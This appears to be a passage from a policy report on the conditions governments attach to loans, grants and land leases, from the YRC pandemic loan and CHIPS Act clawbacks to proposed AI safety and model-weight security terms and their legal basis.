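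Defense officials first planned to recommend certifying YRC, but changed their minds because the Justice Department was suing the company for allegedly overcharging the military. The day after they told the Treasury, it asked for an urgent call with the Defense Secretary, who certified YRC that same day. This account comes from the Congressional Oversight Commission (2023), which Congress had set up to watch the lending. The lone member who wrote the report was a Republican congressman criticizing a loan from a Republican administration, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain his conclusions.

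The government justified the loan mainly by saying that YRC carried 68 percent of the Defense Department's smaller freight shipments, which share a truck with other customers' goods. The Congressional Oversight Commission (2021) could not substantiate this number and estimated the share at 20 to 40 percent. The military's main freight contractor thought other trucking companies could readily absorb YRC's work. Trucking Dive reported that YRC, by then renamed Yellow, objected to the Commission's later conclusion that it should never have received the loan.

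YRC was a very risky borrower. It had struggled for years before the pandemic, and its representative told the Treasury in May 2020 that it would not survive the summer without a loan. The Treasury still lent it $700 million. Of that, $400 million was for new tractors and trailers, which had little to do with pandemic losses, and the Treasury had the first claim on that equipment. The other $300 million covered expenses such as health care and pensions, and for that part the Treasury ranked behind lenders with claims of up to $1.05 billion.

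In return, the Treasury got 29.6 percent of YRC's shares. The stake was worth as much as $233 million in December 2021 and as little as $20 million in May 2023. The Commission argued that the shares were poor protection against default because they would be worth least when the company was failing.

Yellow also broke a pay condition as it collapsed. On July 30, 2023, its financial adviser told the Treasury that the company had paid officers and employees more than $8 million, including a $3.35 million retention payment to the chief executive. The Treasury sent a notice of noncompliance five days later. By August 10, Yellow had replied that the chief executive had voluntarily returned the retention payment. SIGPR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2024) found no other violations of the limits on officers' pay.

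The company filed for bankruptcy that same month. It had owed the government $729.2 million in March, according to Fortune's *Trucking giant Yellow files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, owes US government $700 million* (2023). The debt exceeded the original loan because Yellow could add part of its interest to what it owed.

Yellow repaid the $700 million loan in full in February 2024, with $151 million of interest, a Treasury official confirmed to Trucking Dive. Yellow's freight terminals and other property had sold for almost $2 billion. Yellow estimated that the Treasury's shares were still worth about $72 million, according to Transport Topics' *Yellow Repays $700M COVID-Era Treasury Loan Plus Interest*.

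The Commission had been right about the risk of bankruptcy but too pessimistic about the collateral. If the property had sold for only $1 billion, the lenders ahead of the Treasury could have taken all of it. The loan also failed in its stated purpose, which was to preserve a trucking company that the government called critical. Three years later the company was gone, along with most of its roughly 30,000 jobs.

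### Clear conditions and vague ones

Borrowers in these rescues seem to have mostly kept conditions that set a number or could be checked with a yes-or-no question. Yellow was an exception and violated its pay limit, but the clear limit helped the Treasury respond because it needed to know only what the chief executive had received. He returned the money in less than two weeks. No one could have enforced the small-business program's good-faith test that quickly.

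A lender can't verify a number without the data behind it. The 68 percent claim about YRC was precise, but the military's transport command told the Commission that it had no contractual right to see subcontractors' freight revenue. The government dealt only with the main freight contractor, which dealt with YRC. A lender could have the same problem if it sought information about an AI developer from a data center company.

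The lobbying rule also looked simple, but it restricted only how borrowers used the loan. Suppose a company borrows $10 million and has another $10 million from sales. It can comply without lobbying any less by paying its workers with the loan and its lobbyists with the sales revenue. A ban on using a public loan to train untested AI models would have the same weakness, which lenders could avoid by banning borrowers from training such models with any money.

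Chrysler is the opposite exception, because its conditions were complicated and the board still got large concessions. Chrysler borrowed in three installments, and the board had to make its findings before guaranteeing any of them. The board also had senior officials working on a single company. The Treasury had 35 pandemic borrowers to monitor, and for most of its conditions it relied on what they chose to report.

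## When can a government take its money back?

A government can withhold a borrower's next payment much more easily than it can recover previous ones. Harsher remedies generally require more proof and may recover little if the borrower has run out of money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, set strict rules for recovering public money, but the Commerce Department dropped many of the conditions on its largest grant, to Intel, nine months after signing it.

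### What each remedy requires

The table starts with the mildest remedy and ends with the most severe.

| Remedy | What the government must show | What it gets from an insolvent company |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further draws | The borrower has not met a condition for the next payment | It keeps everything it has not yet paid out |
| Raise the interest rate | A breach for which the contract allows a higher rate | Very little, since the company can't pay what it already owes |
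| Demand immediate repayment | An event of default, after any time allowed for repairs | A claim for the whole debt, alongside other creditors |
| Seize collateral | A default, and a valid claim on the property | The sale price, up to the amount of the debt, after any lender that ranks ahead |
| Claw back money already paid | A breach of a condition that carries a right of recovery | Usually an unsecured claim, paid from whatever secured lenders leave |
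| Sue over false statements | The company knowingly said something false that mattered to the payment | A larger claim, though the extra damages may be worthless |

Suppose the government approves a $500 million loan and the borrower fails after drawing $200 million. The collateral sells for $60 million, leaving the government with an unsecured claim for $140 million. The company owes other unsecured creditors $560 million and has $70 million of other assets, enough to pay all unsecured claims at 10 cents on the dollar. The government gets another $14 million and loses $126 million. It keeps the $300 million it never paid out, which is why stopping draws worked so well at Fisker and Abound.

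Triple damages for fraud would barely help in this example. When a company is liquidated under US bankruptcy law, the punitive part of a claim is paid only after ordinary creditors have been paid in full. Bankruptcy also stops most creditors from seizing the company's property without the court's permission.

Collateral could be a particular problem with an AI developer. If the company rents its computers, its most valuable property may be its model weights. A lender that seized the weights and sold them to the highest bidder might cause the security problem that its loan conditions were meant to prevent.

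### The conditions in the CHIPS Act

Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories and equipment. Most of it went out as grants, although the Commerce Department could use $6 billion to cover the cost of up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). By July 2026 the department had awarded only $6.8 billion in loans, to three companies. A grant with a clawback works somewhat like a loan that the government forgives if the company keeps its promises.

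For ten years after an award, the company may not significantly expand its chip production in a "country of concern", such as China. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, set the limit at 5 percent of a factory's capacity in its rule *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). Suppose a company's Chinese factory can process 1 million wafers (the discs on which chips are made) a year. A new production line for 40,000 more would be within the limit, but if the company added one for 60,000, it could lose its entire award. The rule makes exceptions for some older types of chips.

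Commerce doesn't have to show that the expansion harmed national security or that the company meant to break the rule. But the rule still has to be worded correctly. Its definition of expansion at first mentioned only existing factories, which suggested that a company could build a new one, and Commerce had to publish a correction in the Federal Register in December 2023.

A second condition, the technology clawback, forbids joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities if the technology raises national security concerns. Here Commerce must show that the company acted knowingly, which includes deliberately avoiding the facts. The rule exempts patent licenses, work on technical standards and ordinary customer support. The technology clawback is probably the closest CHIPS precedent for an AI safety term, since a lender could similarly restrict who a developer gives its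 model weights to.

The procedure is fast by government standards. A company must tell Commerce about a planned expansion in advance, and its chief executive must certify the details. Commerce then has 90 days to make an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for more information. If it initially finds a breach, it can suspend payments immediately. After a final finding, the whole award becomes a debt to the government. Interest runs only from the date of the final finding, so the company owes none for the time it held the money before then.

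Losing a multibillion-dollar award over a 6 percent expansion would be very harsh. NIST therefore lets Commerce waive some or all of the repayment if the company agrees to reduce the security risk and does so. The waiver makes the threat of repayment more believable, but it also gives the company something to negotiate over.

Commerce also controlled the money through milestones. Companies paid for construction themselves, and Commerce reimbursed them after they proved they had finished an agreed stage. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) counted 161 milestones across 40 projects. Intel's milestones included spending, factory construction, wafer production and winning outside customers, according to Tech Monitor. The customer milestones addressed the weakness in Solyndra's loan, where DOE's monitoring had focused on construction.

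Each project could have three kinds of dates. There is no penalty for missing an anticipated date. If a company misses a due date, it loses the payment for that milestone. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce can demand earlier payments back. By April 2026 companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates, and no unfinished milestone was due yet, so nobody has tested whether Commerce would enforce the due dates or clawback dates.

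For 27 of the 40 projects, companies also agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The median threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22 percent. On those terms, a project that earned $8.7 billion would owe $220 million. Commerce didn't expect to collect much, but it wanted the terms to encourage honest forecasts, since a company that understated its likely profits to get a bigger grant might have to pay some of the difference later.

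### How Intel's grant became a government stake

Intel signed its CHIPS agreement in November 2024, for up to $7.865 billion across six projects. When the government took its stake in Intel in August 2025, Commerce agreed to pay the rest of the grant at once. Intel's *Form 8-K* of August 22, 2025 puts the total still to be paid at $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.695 billion was the unpaid part of the original award. The other $3.17 billion was for Secure Enclave, a separate program to make chips for the military, and remained subject to that program's conditions.

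The two sides then amended the original agreement. Intel's filing on the amendment lists what changed.

| Condition | After August 27, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before payment | Removed |
| Share cash flow above set thresholds | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Limit chip production in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
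| Spend no CHIPS money on dividends, buybacks or foreign factories | Kept |
| Avoid a change of control involving prohibited buyers | Kept |

Commerce can still seek repayment of some or all of the money if Intel breaks a remaining condition. But it gave up control over $5.695 billion, or 72 percent of the original award, in a single day. Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. GAO reports that Commerce then treated all six projects as complete, including an unfinished factory in Ohio, and stopped requiring progress reports on the old milestones.

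Congress had written most of the surviving conditions into the law, while the milestones and profit-sharing came from Commerce's own negotiations. An AI safety term that an agency added on its own would be similarly easy to remove. Congress could still repeal a term written into the statute, as the 2025 changes to DOE's loan program showed, but doing so would require a vote.

The government's Intel shares were worth about $8.9 billion at the time of the deal and $44.6 billion in July 2026. The profit-sharing terms would probably never have produced a gain close to that. However, the government gets the same gain whether or not Intel builds the factories it originally promised, so the shares are a poor substitute for milestones.

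The deal did include one new condition on Intel's conduct. If Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent within five years, the government can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. At the July 2026 share price of about $103, that right would be worth roughly $20 billion, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. Commerce would only need to prove that Intel's stake had fallen below 51 percent. This is an interesting alternative to a clawback because the penalty grows with the company's value, although the right would be worth nothing if Intel failed.

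Intel also warned investors that a court or another part of the government could later decide that some or all of the deal was unauthorized.

### What happened to the other CHIPS awards

Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Most of the changes were much smaller than Intel's. Nine companies changed their workforce terms, and some no longer had to provide childcare. One company moved its due dates and clawback dates, and its two projects are now due to finish two years late. Commerce also dropped profit-sharing for two projects and revised it for a third.

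New awards often require equity from the start. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government $277 million in shares for a grant of the same amount, and about $302 million in warrants for a $1.3 billion loan. In September 2026, Commerce completed up to $775 million in awards to five quantum computing companies and again took equity in return, according to *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026).

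Commerce awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research center. In August 2025, Commerce declared the agreement void on the grounds that Natcast's creation had violated federal law, not that Natcast had broken its promises. Commerce took back most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for expenses such as leases. Natcast laid off its entire staff.

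Another research recipient kept completing milestones after April 2025, but Commerce stopped paying, and the recipient gave up work in February 2026. The power to withhold money can therefore also hurt recipients that keep their promises. An AI developer that expected the same would have less reason to accept costly safety terms in exchange for future payments.

MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports GAO's finding that the Commerce Department had also not considered whether the program needed recovery audits, which look for overpayments after the money has gone out.

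### How often states enforce clawbacks

US states have used clawbacks for decades when they give companies grants or tax breaks in exchange for jobs. *Clawbacks and the Administration of Economic Development Policy in the Midwest* (Peters 1993) reports that these clawbacks usually recover only part of the subsidy. For example, if a company promised 1,000 jobs and created 800, a proportional clawback would take back 20 percent. A state can enforce that without ruining the company, which makes it more usable than the full repayment in the CHIPS rule.

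Nobody seems to know how often states enforce these terms, because there are no national statistics. Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks business subsidies, found that the Texas Enterprise Fund recovered at least $1.3 million from 12 projects between 2004 and 2009, or roughly $110,000 per project. Illinois found 11 projects in breach in 2008 and tried to recover money from all of them. These cases show that some states enforce clawbacks, but they don't show what share of broken promises those states catch.

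A later Good Jobs First study, *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, found that every state did at least some enforcement. But 10 percent of major state programs didn't require companies to report on jobs or other results, and many more monitored companies poorly. It also found that even states with adequate monitoring often failed to act decisively.

Some of this leniency is deliberate. A survey in Site Selection's *Economic Incentive Programs* (2008), an advertising supplement, found that 19 states could extend deadlines or amend a deal when a company fell short. That can be sensible if a recession caused the shortfall, but it is harder to justify for a safety condition, because an untested model is just as dangerous during a recession.

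### Suing over false statements

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Acting with reckless disregard for the truth counts as acting knowingly, so the government doesn't need to prove intent to defraud. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

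The act covers loans and guarantees as well as contracts. In *United States v. Anchor Mortgage* (2013), a mortgage company had lied to get federal guarantees on 11 home loans. A federal appeals court ruled that the government should subtract the value of the properties from its loss before tripling it. Under that rule, if a borrower lies to get $100 million, repays none of it, and the government recovers $60 million from the collateral, the tripled damages are $120 million. Subtracting the collateral after tripling would make them $240 million.

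Subtracting first = 3 × ($100 million − $60 million) = $120 million

Subtracting afterward = 3 × $100 million − $60 million = $240 million

Under the court's method, if a borrower repaid its whole loan, the government might have no loss to triple. An AI developer that lied about a safety test and then repaid its loan could owe only the penalties, which are at most tens of thousands of dollars per claim. In grant cases, courts have sometimes treated the entire payment as the loss, so a false statement about a grant could cost a company more than one about a loan.

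Cybersecurity cases are the closest precedent for AI safety because they concern a technical standard. LOGZONE, a small defense contractor in Alabama, had to protect sensitive military information under two Navy contracts. It gave itself a perfect 110 for following the required security controls, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government auditors scored it at −170, on a scale that goes down to −203.

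LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026 to settle claims that were only allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The payment was about three-quarters of the value of the contracts, which were worth about $680,000 according to 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors*. Such sums can be trivial for a large firm. Honeywell Aerospace settled a similar case for about $2 million that September, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

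A false security certification can make a company liable to the government even if it is never hacked, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*. That liability may also survive a sale of the business. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million cybersecurity settlement that bound both the contractor and the company that had bought its business.

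A company can sometimes be liable without signing a false certificate. Under a theory called implied certification, asking for payment can imply that the company is following the contract's important terms, as Best Lawyers explains. But the broken term must have mattered to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is very strong evidence that the term didn't matter. An agency that regularly excused missed safety tests could therefore lose its ability to sue over them.

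### Which AI breaches the act could reach

The act would work best against a developer that lied to receive a draw. It might claim to have run an evaluation it never ran, or certify that it stored its model weights under a named security standard, knowing it had skipped the main controls. Hiding a theft of the weights could also count if the developer had to report such incidents before each payment. Employees would often know about these lies, and the whistleblower's share would give them a reason to come forward.

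Unlike a covenant, this liability for past lies would survive early repayment, so a developer couldn't escape it by refinancing. The government generally has at least six years from the violation to sue.

A developer would not be liable under the act if it ran the required tests honestly and released a dangerous model anyway. It also would not be liable if it openly admitted missing a test, although the lender could then stop the next draw. Vague promises such as "we test our models responsibly" are hard to enforce under the act because they are mostly opinion. A specific statement such as "we completed these four tests before release" is easier to enforce because it is either true or false.

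False reports after the last draw are a harder case, because the developer is no longer asking for money. But the act also covers a company that lies to avoid paying the government what it owes. The government could use that provision if the loan agreement required a payment for each breach and the developer concealed a breach.

If a data center company takes out the loan, the developer may never submit anything to the government. The developer could still be liable if it knowingly gave the borrower a false safety certificate that the borrower then used to request a draw. But if the loan doesn't require a certificate, the developer has made no false claim, even if it was careless.

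## Which AI safety terms have governments attached to public support, and what does US law allow?

The US government has drafted detailed safety terms for AI developers, but it attached them to leases of federal land, and President Trump revoked them about six months later. The department that manages the land has since focused on keeping out foreign adversaries. Outside groups have also proposed conditions, but most concern jobs, taxes and electricity. US law would probably let a public lender require many safety practices if Congress had given it broad enough powers.

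### The terms for federal land

In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (January 2025), President Biden told the Defense and Energy Secretaries to look for at least three sites each where companies could build frontier AI data centers, meaning ones capable of training models at about the state of the art. The companies would own the buildings and pay every cost, including fair market rent. The government was offering them land and faster permits, which are valuable, but no loans, so it would have had no loan disbursements to withhold and no debt to call in.

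The order listed ten kinds of lease terms, and four of them dealt with the security of AI or the risks from it.

| Subject | What the companies would have to do | What the order left open |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for model weights | Which standards to follow |
| Evaluations | Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, to facilitate research and evaluations of serious risks | Which tests to run, and what to do after a bad result |
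| Investors | Report who finances the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the Secretaries object to on national security grounds | How much to report |
| National security | Help the government assess the models regularly, and offer it access on at least market terms | How often to assess them |

The security term was the most demanding. It applied to model weights stored at the site and to weights developed through work there, so it seems to have covered a model even after its developer moved a copy elsewhere. Biden also told the Defense Secretary to write regulations within a year to protect computers at Defense Department sites, with penalties for violations. He told the Energy Secretary to impose much the same rules where the law allowed.

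The evaluation term was much weaker. A memorandum of understanding is often not a binding contract, and this one only had to "facilitate" evaluations. No model had to pass a test before release. None of the ten terms mentioned reporting incidents, although the security standards might have required it.

It's also unclear whether the AI developer would have signed anything. The memorandum was for companies that owned or operated the data center, and the order let one company own a site while another ran it. If a developer only rented the computers, as OpenAI plans to do in Ohio, the data center company might have promised to help evaluate models it did not control.

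Officials had wide discretion to weaken the terms. The Secretaries had to include them only to the extent consistent with their legal powers and with national defense, national security or the public interest, "as appropriate". A Secretary who thought evaluations would delay an important project could have used this wording to omit the evaluations. Some flexibility made sense, because the government was still working out how to protect model weights, and the order told the AI Safety Institute to write security guidelines for frontier training.

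Competition for the sites might have made up for some of this. Applicants had to submit a security plan, which the Secretaries would consider when picking winners, so a company eager for the land could have offered more than the minimum. But safety and security measures were only one of 16 listed considerations, along with financing, energy efficiency, labor standards and others. The leases would also have required enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and set a target of full operation by the end of 2027.

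The Energy Department never signed a lease on these terms. Biden's order called for the department to invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and announce winners by the end of June. In April, it was still asking companies for information about 16 candidate sites, according to the Federal Register. On July 23, Trump revoked Biden's order in the same order that called for loans and other financial support for data centers. The new order also directs agencies to make federal land available but contains no AI safety terms.

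### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). The former uranium plant in Ohio where OpenAI now plans its campus was one of the 16 candidates but was not chosen.

The department invited proposals for the four sites in September and October 2025. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* explains that companies would take the land as it was, build and run the projects themselves, and eventually decommission them. The winners would still have to negotiate their leases. The law firm was unsure whether developers would find the terms commercially acceptable.

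The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows the department's concern about foreign influence. It accepts only companies organized under US law with majority American ownership and control. Each applicant has to disclose its own foreign connections and those of its partners, and update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change. The department keeps checking for foreign influence throughout the lease, and if it finds a risk, it can demand that a person or company leave the project. If a serious risk cannot be reduced enough, the department can end the lease. The company cannot appeal the department's decision on the review.

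These security conditions carry a serious penalty, and they might make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model by investing in the data center that houses it. But a wholly American company can still have poor security, and a company's ownership does not show how dangerous its models are.

Two of the ordinary property terms could also be useful for AI safety. A tenant needs the department's written approval to sublet, and the department can refuse for "any justifiable reason". If a data center company wanted to sublet to an AI developer, the department could ask the developer for safety commitments before approving the sublease. Officials can also enter the property at reasonable times, whereas Constellation gave DOE a general right to visit only after a default or a bad enough downgrade. An inspector could check locks and guards during a visit but would learn little about a model's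 capabilities.

Applicants develop the leased land with their own money, and the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* describes the leases as "solely funded by the applicants". However, applicants may also seek a loan from the department's loan office, and on one of the two Oak Ridge areas the department can make a lease conditional on the loan. As both landlord and lender, the department would have more ways to respond to a breach, especially if the lease and the loan contained the same safety terms.

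One of the security rules already applies to the department's lending. A 2024 spending law bars any "entity of concern," as defined in the CHIPS and Science Act, from receiving a loan of $10 million or more in department funds. The term covers companies on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms facing export restrictions. It also covers any company that the Energy Secretary determines poses an unmanageable threat to national security or an unmanageable risk of intellectual property theft. Congress can therefore put a security condition on every large loan from an agency, and this one is fairly easy to check because most of it depends on published lists.

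### Security in the AI exports program

Trump signed another AI order on the day he revoked Biden's. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, loosely connects federal credit with AI security. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of American AI for sale abroad. Each package must include computing hardware, data systems, AI models, applications, and measures to keep the models and systems secure. The packages Commerce selects get priority access to federal export finance, including loans and guarantees.

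The order sets no minimum standard for the security measures, so Commerce could demand strong protection for model weights before selecting a package, or it could accept a few paragraphs about cybersecurity. It also doesn't require evaluations or incident reports.

In export credit, the borrower is often the foreign customer, since the loan is meant to help it buy American goods. A loan condition might therefore bind a foreign data center company but not the American firm that trained the model. The Commerce Department could avoid this problem by obtaining promises from the developer when it selects the package, before any lender is involved.

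Commerce began asking companies for comments on the program in October 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists the program as one of the ways the government has already started to bail out the industry. It also cites a "concierge" service that the State Department was piloting in February 2026 to speed up exports of AI infrastructure to a group of partner countries. An agency judged on sales may be reluctant to slow them down to check the security of what customers are buying.

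### Support in return for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy, made the clearest proposal to give AI companies public support in exchange for better security. In early 2025, it argued that these companies spend too little on protecting their models because a company that paid for defenses against Chinese state hackers would fall behind competitors that did not, and because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public.

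Suppose better security costs a developer $200 million and cuts the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion.

Expected saving for the company = $1 billion × 0.10 = $100 million

Expected saving for everyone, including the company = $6 billion × 0.10 = $600 million

The company would lose money by paying for the security, but society as a whole would gain. If the government offered support worth more than $100 million on condition that the company improved its security, the company would gain too.

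IFP proposes a version of this bargain called "Special Compute Zones", for data centers that use at least 5 gigawatts of power. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits. In return, the firms that build, operate and use the data centers would have to protect them against the most sophisticated attackers. The users are often AI developers, so the requirement would apply to them too.

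IFP listed existing standards that the firms could follow, such as the Defense Department's highest level of cybersecurity certification for contractors and the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. A lender could put these into a contract without writing its own standards. But IFP thought they would not be enough against the best attackers, so it also wanted the government to test the data centers by attacking them, screen staff for sensitive jobs and help design the buildings. Lenders can't do most of that, so a loan agency would need help from the intelligence services.

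IFP pointed out that federal programs have set similar conditions before. Recipients of smart-grid grants in 2009 had to carry out cybersecurity plans, and the government later asked for projects under its grid-resilience grants to align with named security standards. These examples show that such terms are normal, though IFP gave no evidence on how well recipients complied.

IFP supported the basic idea of Biden's order but thought its security terms were too weak. It also objected to the clean-power requirement, because it expected natural gas to supply much of the electricity in the near term. Trump's order removed both the clean-power requirement and the security terms.

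IFP's conditions mainly address theft. They would make a dangerous model harder to steal but would do little to stop a developer from releasing one itself.

### Support in return for public benefits

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of large technology companies, wants Congress to first roll back subsidies for AI companies and data centers, then attach strict conditions to whatever remains. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* says nobody should use the conditions to justify new funding, so the institute would presumably reject IFP's bargain.

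Its conditions would stop recipients from taking state and local tax breaks or buying back shares. Data centers would have to pay the full cost of their electricity supply, run on renewable energy and hire local staff. Executives at any company that builds, finances or operates a subsidized data center could earn no more than $5 million a year until the government had comprehensive rules to protect the public from data center harms. None of the conditions requires evaluations, security for model weights or reports of AI incidents.

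The enforcement rules, however, would suit a safety condition well. Breaking a condition would automatically trigger a clawback in proportion to the breach, and agencies would have to check compliance against independent data instead of taking the company's word. For a promise about jobs, for example, an agency would look at unemployment insurance records. The Treasury's checks on its pandemic loans were much weaker. For AI safety, though, no equivalent of a payroll record shows whether a developer tested its model properly.

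AI Now also proposes a sensible way to handle companies that borrow through subsidiaries. Recipients would have to name every firm involved in a data center, including the end users, and the conditions on subsidies and disclosure would apply to the parent company and all its affiliates. A parent would then find it harder to avoid a safety duty by creating a new company to sign the loan. The rule might not cover a developer that is only a tenant, unless Congress extended it to tenants.

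The full set of conditions would probably put off many borrowers. Banks repaid their bailout money early partly to escape pay limits, and AI companies have more lucrative options than banks had in 2009. The renewable energy requirement would also rule out data centers supplied by the restarted reactor that DOE has already financed. If Congress added safety terms to this list, companies might reject the whole set because of the pay cap or the energy rules, even if the safety terms cost little.

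### What to do after an AI crash

Two reports from 2026 consider what the government should do if investment in AI collapses. In *After the AI Crash*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) compares AI investment with revenue. J.P. Morgan analysts expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $17 billion in combined revenue in 2025. Their revenue was growing quickly, and by March 2026 both had reported an annual rate of roughly $20 billion, so the gap alone doesn't prove that a crash is coming.

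Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies, but says the public should get something, such as shares, in return for any relief. He also proposes that the government buy data centers from failed owners and turn them into a public cloud, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now*. His other proposals include expanding unemployment insurance, separating the ownership of AI models from that of data centers, and creating a new regulator for digital markets. None of these proposals makes public support depend on AI safety practices. The public cloud would come closest, because the government could set safety rules for anyone who used its computers.

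His argument for preparing early applies to safety conditions too. In a crisis, Congress uses whatever proposals are ready and leaves out ideas that take time to develop. If no one has drafted a usable evaluation requirement before an AI developer needs rescuing, the loan will probably carry limits on dividends and pay instead.

Ramzanali also worries that tax breaks or overpriced government contracts could amount to a slow bailout without looking like one, as he told Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*. A slow bailout would be the worst form of support for someone who wanted safety conditions, because companies would get the money gradually, from many governments, without having to ask for a rescue.

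The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026) argues that the government should let failing AI companies fail. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, considers bankruptcy law adequate for technology firms. An AI company can keep operating while a court reorganizes its debts, whereas a bank's customers can't wait months to get their deposits back. The institute wants the government to help workers, pensioners and electricity customers, and to make private companies disclose their finances as listed companies do. These disclosures would cover debts and earnings, not AI incidents.

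It also argues that the AI industry has no great strategic importance. That is hard to accept when the military is already adopting models from private developers. But even if AI is strategically important, the government does not have to save every company that makes it, because a competitor could hire a failed company's engineers and buy its computers.

Refusing bailouts would give up the chance to impose strict conditions when an AI developer is most likely to accept them. It would also leave a bankruptcy court to decide who gets the company's model weights, and the highest bidder might not be the safest owner. Congress could address this risk by requiring a security review before any sale of frontier model weights, whether or not the company had ever received public money.

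### What a loan statute allows

A federal agency can't attach a condition to a loan without authority from Congress. The 2005 act behind DOE's program lets the Energy Secretary set the terms of loan guarantees, after consulting the Treasury and within the statute's limits. That wording is broad, but a court would decide for itself whether it covers AI safety, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

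DOE could most easily defend a term that protects the project it is financing. Constellation's cybersecurity covenant is one example, because a successful attack could shut down the reactor whose revenue repays the loan. DOE would find it much harder to justify requiring a power company's customer to test its AI models for knowledge of biological weapons. A company could argue that DOE was using an energy program to regulate AI. The Supreme Court has also said that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and judges might decide that a rule for the whole AI industry is one of them.

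The borrower might never sue over a safety condition, since it would have agreed to it and would want to keep a good relationship with its lender. A modest condition is therefore fairly unlikely to be challenged in practice, even if its legal basis is uncertain. The risk is greater for a strict condition, because a borrower could challenge it when the government tried to enforce it.

Congress has given the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, less freedom. Under its charter, the bank should generally refuse credit for nonfinancial reasons only when the President determines that a refusal would be in the national interest. The charter's examples include terrorism, nuclear proliferation and human rights. The President could plausibly make the same finding about an AI company with very poor security, but the bank's staff could not require an evaluation on their own authority.

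IFP suggested the Defense Production Act as another source of authority. The act lets the President lend money to expand industries that matter for national defense, and IFP argued that the government could attach security requirements to these loans. Because AI security is clearly related to defense, the act would be a more natural fit than an energy statute. Its lending powers apply "without regard to the limitations of existing law", though IFP acknowledged that this phrase has limits and mostly wanted to use it to speed up permits.

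Congress could settle the question by writing safety terms into a loan program, as it did with the wage and shipping rules in DOE's loans.

### Conditions that affect speech

The Constitution limits the conditions that even Congress can set. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether. A loan condition therefore isn't necessarily constitutional just because the AI developer could have turned down the loan.

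The leading modern case on funding and speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. They could not spend the money promoting prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups challenged the second condition, and the Supreme Court struck it down. The Court said Congress can decide which activities to fund but cannot use the funding to control what recipients say outside the program.

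A lender could therefore require a developer to test the models that a loan helps it train. It probably could not make the company declare that advanced AI threatens humanity, or stop it from using its own money to campaign against AI regulation. The lobbying rule for pandemic loans avoided this problem by covering only the loan money, but that also made it easy for companies to get around.

Most safety terms regulate what a company does, which makes them easier to defend legally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court reasoned that because Congress could have required equal access directly, it could also make that access a condition of funding. Securing model weights and running tests are conduct in much the same sense as giving recruiters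 access. A lender could probably apply these terms to every model the developer trains, including those the developer funds itself, as long as the loan statute allowed that. A condition on the opinions a model may express would be far riskier, because it would look like censorship.

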